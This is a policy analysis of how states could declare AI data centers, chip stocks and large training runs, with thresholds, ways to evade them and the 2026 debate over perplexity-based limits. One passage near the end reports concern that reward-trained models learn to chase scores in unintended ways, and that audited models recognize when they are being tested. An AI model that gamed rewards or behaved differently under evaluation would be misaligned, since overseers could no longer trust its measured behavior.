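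The reply is weaker for smaller sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, and says sites below 100 MW are harder to find. Rivals might well not know about the fictional state's 45 MW site. The objection is strongest for such sites, but rivals would also learn the most from declarations of them, since an entry for a site they had already photographed would add little.

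Declaring a vaguer location, such as the municipality, would do little to protect a site from attack. When *The New York Times* reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of Madison County and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A foreign government that knew the municipality could do the same. A promise not to attack listed sites, like the one between India and Pakistan, would address the risk more directly, if the declaring state believed it.

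### Training one model across several sites

A site list also relies on the assumption that a large training run needs a large site. Distributed training, in which several data centers train the same model, makes this assumption less reliable. In one common method, each site trains on a different share of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the model.

The main constraint on training a model across several sites is the connection between them. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and the changes to its parameters take up two terabytes. Sending them over a link of 10 gigabytes per second takes 200 seconds. If each training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the chips spend most of their time waiting. If the sites exchange changes only once every 500 steps, they train for 10,000 seconds between transfers, and each transfer adds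 2% to that time. With less frequent exchanges, the model may learn somewhat less from each step, so the run could need more computing.

Google has trained a version of Gemini across several data centers, using fast links that let the sites combine their work at every step. Smaller experiments have worked with much less communication. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, repeats a Chinese project's claim that its computing network, which spans 40 cities, reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. This self-reported figure is weak evidence about training frontier models.

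*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives the example of replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if splitting up the training run made it cost 30% more, a government that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity in 2023, so a state might not even need new buildings.

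The fictional state could use the same method to hide its smallest site. If it moved the site's 30,000 H100-equivalents into ten buildings of 3,000 each, every building would need 4.5 MW and fall below both thresholds suggested above. With a 30% penalty, the ten buildings could still perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than 17 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

If the threshold were lowered to 3,000, the state could still avoid it by dividing the chips among more buildings. A better rule would add up the chips at all the sites that one owner, operator or user controls, and require the state to list every site if the total passed 5,000 H100-equivalents. That rule would be fairly easy for an honest government to follow, and it would prevent a government from hiding chips by claiming that its small sites were exempt.

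The network-links field would only partly help. A very fast connection between two sites would suggest that they can train together, but the slower link in the example is modest for a commercial data center and would attract little attention. A rival would also struggle to find ten ordinary buildings that the state had left off its list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* therefore recommends monitoring both sites and chips, but says chips would probably be the more reliable target because a state needs them wherever it trains.

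## Declaring chip holdings

Chips are easier to track than small data centers, partly because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making their main processors. A rival can therefore compare a declared stock of chips, at least roughly, with production and sales.

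### Putting different chips on one scale

The form must first define an AI chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced processors, though current AI chips are distinguished by large high-bandwidth memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI. Their rules therefore apply to any group of chips that could train or run AI models and whose combined capacity exceeds a threshold.

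They measure capacity by total processing performance (TPP), which US export controls also use:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip performs each second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. For any stock of chips:

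H100-equivalents = number of chips × TPP per chip / 15,824

The fictional state's largest site has 150,000 H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the site could reach that capacity with about 65,000 TPUv7s. It would need 60,000 of Nvidia's B200 or about 197,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Counting chips alone would make a site with Huawei chips look about three times as large as a site with either of the others.

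"Sparse" speeds, which manufacturers often advertise, can distort the result. They assume that the chip can skip some calculations involving zeros, and they can be twice the ordinary speed. The formula excludes them, and the form should too. The choice of precision can also distort the result. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same either way. But a chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits and ran four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16 would have a TPP of 15,824 at 16 bits and 31,648 at 8 bits. A state with 100,000 of these chips could truthfully declare either 100,000 or 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds where it can, whereas the figures here use 16-bit ones.

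### The register in Article V

Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out a full chip register. Each state would list every "covered chip cluster", meaning a group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the amount in 16 H100s). Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or they work together over a network. Three eight-H100 servers in one building would be a covered cluster.

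Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to match their limits on training. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring training runs under their treaty, and two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, above which the treaty bans training runs.

For each cluster, the state gives the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. The state must submit the first register within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. Even if the fictional state's largest site grew as fast as the world's largest has, it would only go from 150,000 to about 200,000 H100-equivalents between updates.

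The state must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and an international technical body has to approve the move. Broken, surplus and retired chips stay on the register as working chips until that body certifies their destruction. Owners may not salvage or resell the parts without permission.

A state could do much of this on its own, but some provisions need a treaty because they give an outside body authority over the state's property.

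| Article V provision | In a voluntary pledge |
|---|---|
| Location, type and number of chips | Yes |
| All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | No, a higher threshold |
| Serial numbers | Recorded at home, not handed over |
| Connections between chips | Only the links between sites |
| Update every 90 days | Yes |
| Notice of transfers | Yes, for large ones |
| Outside approval of transfers | No, needs a treaty |
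| Certified destruction | No, needs a treaty |

A threshold of 16 chips is too low for a pledge because a government could easily break the pledge by accident. Scher and colleagues think it is probably fairly easy to find data centers with 10,000 chips, unclear at 1,000, and perhaps quite difficult below 100. A state that promised to list every cluster above 16 would probably miss some at universities and start-ups, making its declaration unintentionally false. Applying the threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents suggested for sites to the total that one owner, operator or user controls avoids most of these omissions.

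Scher and colleagues also describe a staged start, in which states would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The fictional state would then list its two larger sites within 10 days and the smallest within 40. Scher and colleagues warn that this schedule gives a state more opportunity to hide chips. But a pledge could not prevent that anyway, and an early partial list seems better than a long wait for a full one.

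Scher and colleagues suggest that governments fill in the register using mandatory reporting, sales records from chip distributors, interviews with people who build data centers, and police investigations where they suspect concealment.

### A national total, site totals or serial numbers

A single national figure is the least revealing option and the hardest to check. For the fictional state, that figure is 300,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose a rival estimates between 250,000 and 400,000. If the state left out its smallest site and declared 270,000, the false figure would fit the estimate as well as the true one.

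Site totals give the rival more to check. It can compare the declared 150,000 H100-equivalents with the 225 MW of power and cooling at that site, and ask about the excess if the chips would need only half of that capacity. To hide the smallest site, the state would have to leave a whole building off the list and rely on nobody noticing it.

Serial numbers identify each chip, so a state can't list the same chips at two sites. They also make inspections much quicker. Suppose the largest site holds 160,000 identical chips, but the state has listed serial numbers for only 150,000. An inspector who checked 50 chips at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one unlisted chip, since 1 − 0.9375^50 is about 0.96. Without serial numbers, the inspector would have to count every chip at the site.

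Under a pledge without inspections, declaring serial numbers would mostly help the country where the chips' designer is based. American officials could ask Nvidia which customer first bought each chip China declared, and so trace smuggling routes. China would learn much less from an American list, because Chinese companies would have designed few of the chips on it.

A state could keep its chips' serial numbers secret and give its rival only a cryptographic hash of the list, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if even one digit in the file does. If the two states later agreed on inspections, the first could hand over the list and prove that it had not been altered since. For the pledge, the best level of detail is probably a total for each site, broken down by chip model so that others can redo the conversion.

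### Chips that are hard to count

A government can train a model on chips it rents in another country. The host state would declare the chips, but its declaration might not reveal who was using them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar point about a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

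The United States has begun to regulate such rentals. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Overseas data centers that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China now need an American license, and those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. By the formula above, 12 million TPP is about 758 H100-equivalents, well below the 5,000 suggested for a declaration. At 40% utilization, that many chips could still complete a serious training run of 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, more than half the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

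A declaration should have a separate line for computing capacity that the state's public bodies and companies rent abroad. If the state added rented chips to its main total, both it and the host state would count them.

Foreign firms' chips on national soil raise the opposite problem. If a foreign cloud company owned the fictional state's smallest site, the state would have 300,000 H100-equivalents by location but 270,000 by ownership. Location is the better rule because the host government can enforce its laws in the building and a rival can see the building from above. The yearly civil plutonium form already has separate lines for foreign-owned material at home and a state's own material abroad. Chips on a foreign military base would need an exception, since the host may have no right to count them.

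Smuggled chips are more awkward to declare, because an honest entry is evidence that somebody broke another country's law. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, says such totals are uncertain because nobody knows what share of smuggling remains hidden. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which set only a minimum. If those schemes involved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half the smuggling hidden and a million with 90% hidden.

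A government with many smuggled chips would have a strong reason to lie if it had to declare how the owner obtained each chip. The declaration should cover only what chips there are and where they are. The exporting country could also promise not to use the declaration to prosecute anyone, although it would still learn that chips had got past its export controls. Even then, the declared total could be too low, because private buyers of smuggled chips may hide them from their own government.

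A state could declare the correct number of domestically designed chips but understate how powerful they are. Outsiders can buy an Nvidia chip and test it, but they couldn't do this with a chip that a state made and never sold abroad. If the state declared 100,000 such chips at half an H100 each when each really matched an H100, it would hide 50,000 H100-equivalents. The entry should therefore give the chip's memory and its speed at a stated precision. The state could also offer a few samples for testing, though it might refuse if it regarded the design as secret.

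Broken and stored chips also need their own lines. Without a rule, the fictional state could write off 5% of its chips each year as broken. After two years it would have removed almost 30,000 H100-equivalents from its list, nearly as many as its smallest site holds. A rival couldn't tell whether those chips were scrap or running somewhere else. Article V keeps such chips in the count until somebody certifies their destruction. Under a pledge, the state could list retired chips separately, with the date and the name of the firm that destroyed them. That is weaker evidence, but others could at least question the firm named in a false entry.

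Chips in storage can be a large part of a fast-growing stock. Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months after delivery. If the fictional state received 20,000 H100-equivalents a month and took three months to install them, it would have 60,000 in storage, equal to a fifth of the number it had running.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

Companies own most AI chips, and outsiders already estimate how many each has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) gives estimates for the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese buyers as a group. It reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. By its estimates, Google had the most capacity at the end of 2025, largely because of the chips it designs itself.

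This concentration would make an American declaration easier to compile, since the government could get most of its figures from a handful of firms. However, these firms also hold chips abroad, which the host states would declare.

The estimates rely on company disclosures, chip makers' revenue and analysts' figures, and Epoch AI publishes a range with most of them. They are a useful but rough check on a declared national total. They generally assign chips to a company without tracking which country the chips are in. The Chinese figure covers chips that companies based in China appear to have bought, including any held abroad, but not smuggled chips, so an honest Chinese total could differ considerably from it.

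Chip ownership is also a poor indicator of who trains models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing capacity they use, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use.

### American chip-tracking law and location checks

The United States may soon require chip owners abroad to prove where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect smuggled chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the company, and location signals from the chip as options. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially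 infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them.

On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Paktechstan's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. The Act had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

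The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. The option of company statements seems weaker still, since nobody would check them.

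CSET researchers compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip remotely. They concluded that only physical inspections and location signals, or "pings", are currently good enough. In all of the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, pings found at least as many smuggled chips per dollar as physical inspections.

A ping check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip must be within 100 kilometers of the server. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer than it is. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location,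 for example by having another computer answer in its place.

CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait. The imprecision could be useful for a declaration, because a state could let others confirm that its chips were in the declared region without revealing which building they were in. But the check covers only chips that respond to it, so it can't find a chip that the state has left off its list and disconnected from the internet.

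Nvidia has started to act before the law passes. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News reports that the software covers about 100,000 chips and that Nvidia gave no start date. Even if each chip equaled 2.5 H100s, the total would be less than 2% of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in January.

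Under these measures, Washington would learn more about other countries' chip holdings, but those countries would learn nothing about American data centers, because the Act applies to chips abroad. The Act would also miss the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China would have more reason to accept location checks if American chips were subject to them too.

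### What an honest count would give away

China has a good reason not to publish an honest count of its chips, because the count would show the United States how well U.S. export controls are working. Washington could keep the controls if the count were low, or, if it were high, look for the smuggling routes or domestic factories that explained it and try to close the gap in the controls.

A low count can also expose a military weakness. A state with 20,000 H100-equivalents might prefer its rival to believe it has 200,000. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted of long-range missiles that the Soviet Union mostly did not have, and an honest declaration would have ended the bluff. But the boasts also fed American fears of a "missile gap" and helped to justify a large American build-up. Appearing stronger than it is can therefore hurt a weak state, particularly if its rival has the money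 to respond.

Declaring ranges would protect some of this information. Suppose the form used bands that double in size, such as 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents and 200,000 to 400,000. If export controls had cut the fictional state's stock from 370,000 to 300,000, both figures would fall in the second band, and a rival could not tell how much the controls had achieved. A much larger gap, such as between 20,000 and 300,000, would still be obvious, though a rival's intelligence service would probably know about it already.

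A band for the national total can also hide a secret program. The fictional state's total falls between 200,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents with or without the 30,000 at its smallest site, so the state could leave that site out and still report the correct band. If it had to list every site and give a band for each, the smallest would appear as 25,000 to 50,000, and leaving it out would make the declaration false. A rival would still not know the exact number of chips at any site. But if each site grew as fast as the world's largest has, it would move up a band about every seven months, so the declarations would soon reveal the growth.

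## Registering large training runs

Lists of sites and chips show how much training a state could do. A register of training runs would also show how much it does, which outsiders can hardly observe for themselves.

### Estimating the size of a run

A developer can work out roughly how large a run will be before it starts. Suppose the fictional state uses its whole largest site for 100 days:

- 150,000 H100-equivalents × 989 trillion operations per second ≈ 1.48 × 10^20 operations per second at peak
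- 1.48 × 10^20 × 40% utilization ≈ 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second in practice
- 5.9 × 10^19 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Utilization is the least certain of these numbers. The same run comes to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization and 6.4 × 10^26 at 50%, so the operator should give a forecast beforehand and a measured total afterwards. The register also has to record which arithmetic precision each entry refers to, because with 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the same chips could perform about 10^27 operations in the same time.

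Developers also have a second method, which starts from the model. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For most models:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 85 trillion tokens would therefore also take about 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. A government could ask its companies for both estimates and question any large difference between them.

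### How the run threshold fixes the site threshold

At 40% utilization, one H100-equivalent performs about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP in 180 days, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 16,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 24 MW. Suppose a state had to register runs above 10^26 FLOP but list only sites above 50,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 40,000 could finish such a run in 73 days without being listed. The state would still have to register the run, but if it didn't, a rival would have no declared site to ask about.

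President Biden's 2023 order told companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. This left a gap, because a cluster just below the second threshold could complete a 10^26-operation run in 29 days at 40% utilization.

The suggested site threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents is low enough if runs must be registered at 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take 5,000 H100-equivalents about 19 months, or 10 months with 8-bit arithmetic, and by then newer methods would probably have overtaken the model. But the site threshold is too high if runs must be registered at 10^25 operations, because 1,600 H100-equivalents can complete such a run in 180 days and 4,900 can complete it in two months.

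Lowering the site threshold to 1,600 would close the gap, but governments might struggle to find every holding of that size. It seems better to leave the site threshold at 5,000 and require an entry for every run above 10^25 FLOP, wherever it takes place. Rivals would have little ability to check runs on the smaller holdings. They could still check the fictional state's three sites, which matter most because each could perform 10^25 FLOP within ten days.

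### Existing thresholds and what they trigger

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | What it triggers | H100-equivalents needed in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty on superintelligence | Approval and monitoring of the run | 2 |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty on superintelligence | A ban | 160 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | 1,600 |
| 10^26 | 2023 US order (revoked) | Reports on current and planned training | 16,000 |
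| 10^26 | California and New York laws | Safety duties, but no notice of training | 16,000 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as a possible "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Companies plan large runs well ahead, so the duty can arise before training begins. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which lets it cover unusually efficient ones. The Act's exclusion for defense and national security would leave out many state programs.

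The American order came closer to a register of planned runs. It covered "ongoing or planned" training, the security of the process, and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on large runs that were under way or planned within six months, but the rule never took effect.

US state laws kept the compute threshold from Biden's executive order but not its reporting duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, traces the high American thresholds to that order and finds four duties that recur across American and international frameworks: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. None of these duties requires a developer to report a training run before it starts.

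Congress had not filled the gap by early December 2026. Three federal proposals would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but their published summaries include no requirement to give notice of training. One of the three, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. This requirement would apply only after training, and it would probably not cover models that are never released.

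The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets much lower thresholds because it aims to stop dangerous models from being built. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. A declaration doesn't stop anything, so there is less reason to set its threshold that low. At 10^24 FLOP, an honest government would have to find every run that used 160 chips for six months, and it would surely miss some.

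For a pledge, 10^25 FLOP looks like the best starting threshold, because evidence from December 2026 suggests that 10^26 is already too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, adds that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June.

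The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10^26. Even so, a register with that threshold could have left out most of a leading developer's models for the year.

### What an entry would hold

The fictional state's 100-day run might produce these entries:

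| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| Before | Operator and responsible agency; site; 150,000 H100-equivalents; start on 1 March for 100 days; forecast of 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision; new model or further training of a registered one |
| During | Actual start date; any move to another site; any pause of more than two weeks; any rise of more than a quarter in the forecast |
| After | End date; measured FLOP, divided between pretraining, reinforcement learning and producing training data; other models whose outputs the developer used; whether the operator released, kept or deleted the model |

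Each run should have a reference number, and entries for any later training of the same model should repeat it. If the defense ministry trained the model further a year later, readers could then follow its history and add up the computing used to train it. Entries for failed and abandoned runs should stay on the register. Otherwise a state could report a run as abandoned, remove its entry and keep the model.

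The state would not have to disclose its code, training data, model design, parameters, test results or intended use of the model. A FLOP total does not reveal these. A total of 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP could come from training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 85 trillion tokens, or one with 2 trillion parameters on half as many tokens.

The declared figure does reveal something about efficiency, however. If the model later became public, a rival could compare its abilities with the computing used to train it and learn that better methods existed, though not what they were. McCandlish accepted that publishing even an approximate figure for Claude had a competitive disadvantage. Declaring only a band would reduce this disadvantage. If the boundaries were 10^25, 3 × 10^25, 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 10^27, the example run would fall in the last band, and a rival would know its size only to within about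 a factor of three.

### What a compute threshold misses

The most serious weakness is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish expects algorithms to improve faster as AI does more of the research. In the LessWrong post, backslashN worries that this could weaken most proposed international agreements based on computing, since holdings too small to monitor could soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

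A state could lower the threshold over time to compensate, but this would work only for a while. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10^25 would have to drop to 2.5 × 10^24 after two years. About 400 H100-equivalents could perform that much computing in 180 days, so the register would start to fill up with university projects.

For reinforcement learning, the register should count the computing used to generate attempts at a task as well as the computing used to learn from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from one takes about six, but the software may learn from only some of the model's attempts. If it learns from only one in ten of the tokens generated, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used for learning, and a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than three-quarters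 of the computing. A run's entry should also name every site that generates attempts, because generation is easy to spread across many small sites that only have to send back finished attempts.

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. Suppose a ministry trains an existing 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens written by a stronger model. This would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10^25 threshold, but the ministry's model may pick up much of the stronger one's skill in the subjects those tokens cover. The AI Act's recitals also count the compute used to generate such data, but the total would still be far below the threshold. A threshold can't really solve this problem, and the field for other models' outputs would help only if the new model was large enough to need an entry.

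Adding up successive runs on one model, as the sample scope clause does, creates the opposite problem. Read literally, the clause would cover any ministry that downloaded a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and briefly trained it further, so it should also set a minimum for the added training. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. But a third of the fictional state's example run is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, itself a very large run. A fixed minimum of 10^24 FLOP would be safer. An agency that retrained a registered model on 1,000 H100-equivalents every day would then have to file an entry after about a month.

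Runs on separate models are harder to add up. In 90 days the smallest site could complete nine runs of just under 10^25 FLOP each, and none would need an entry. They might be unrelated experiments or parts of a single project to find the best design for a larger model. For each listed site, the state could also report the total computing that each operator used there for training and experiments during the year. This would show the scale of the work without anyone having to settle which runs belonged together.

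The register would also not show how heavily a state uses a finished model. Running a model with 1 trillion parameters takes about 2 trillion operations per token. Even at 10% utilization, the largest site could run about 150,000 copies at once, each generating 50 tokens a second. If those copies were doing AI research or looking for flaws in another country's software, a rival might care more about them than about the next training run. The rival could estimate how many copies were possible only from the chip and site lists.

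### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that tracks ability more directly than computing does. It concerns pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

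On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use the measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. The main proposal is quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. On OpenAI's own code, its released model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732, according to 机器之心.

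OpenAI's leaders followed this up on 30 November by calling for agreed limits on how smart AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it reflects a broad range of abilities in one number, keeps changing after models reach the maximum score on ordinary tests, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

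Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The clearest is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

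| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's next objection is that a company can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, it could change how it ends pretraining and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers pay for what the final model can do, so a poor loss wouldn't drive them away. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter "Z", which has infinite perplexity but could still be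 extremely capable. They think auditors would catch a trick that crude, but they are less sure about subtler ones, such as a change in the training objective.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more intensive reinforcement learning on smaller models. Flaws in the reward can then teach a model to chase high scores in ways its developers did not want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misbehavior scores fell with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

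Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 60. If one splits the passage into 60 tokens and the other into 100, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this, as long as both models are tested on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared set of texts.

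They still support a perplexity limit because even an imperfect one could slow progress and be improved later. It is uncertain how much it would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models whose parameters anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best ones. If that also held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

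Both companies are arguing about a limit, but a declaration needs only a trigger for reporting. For that purpose, the practical case against perplexity is stronger than any of Kaplan's objections. Developers can forecast a model's final loss but can't measure it until pretraining is over, so it would be a poor trigger for advance notice. A rival also can't check the reported loss without access to the model, but it can at least compare a declared FLOP total with the size of the site.

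The amount of computing used in training should therefore remain the main trigger for registration, with a second trigger based on ability to catch efficient models that fall below the computing threshold. A state could promise to register any of its models that matched the best publicly available model on an agreed set of tests, however little computing it took. The tests should be run on the finished model, because testing it before reinforcement learning would repeat the main fault of perplexity. A dishonest state could avoid the duty by not running the tests, so the promise would mostly help honest governments avoid accidental omissions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, suggests tracking how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI, which neither trigger would capture.

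### Notice before a run or after it

Advance notice of a training run lets a rival ask questions before the new model exists. It can also prevent a false alarm, because the rival already has an explanation for a sudden rise in activity at a large site. But it reveals more than a missile launch notice does, because competitors learn when a new model is likely to arrive and a saboteur learns when an attack would do the most damage.

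A report filed after a training run is more accurate and less sensitive, but it may come too late to be of much use. If the fictional state had 30 days to report its 100-day run, a rival might not learn of the run until 130 days after it began. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026, each with a higher capability score than the last. At that pace, a report could describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

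The EU's rule falls between the two. Suppose a developer waited until a run had passed 10^25 FLOP and then took the full two weeks allowed to give notice. A 100-day run at the largest site would pass the threshold on its second day, so the notice would arrive by about day 16. But if a run ended soon after passing the threshold, the notice would arrive only after training was over.

Advance notice seems worth the burden for state programs, because the pledge is meant to rule out secret government work. A short notice two weeks before the start could give only the site, the dates and the size band, and leave the rest for the final entry. If a smaller run grew unexpectedly, the state would have to file as soon as it forecast that the run would pass the threshold.

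Private runs could be registered within 30 days of finishing, so that companies would not have to tell foreign governments about their next product, though some already disclose part of their plans. Anthropic, for example, said on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. However, the later deadline would give a government a reason to pass off its own run as a private one to gain several months of secrecy.

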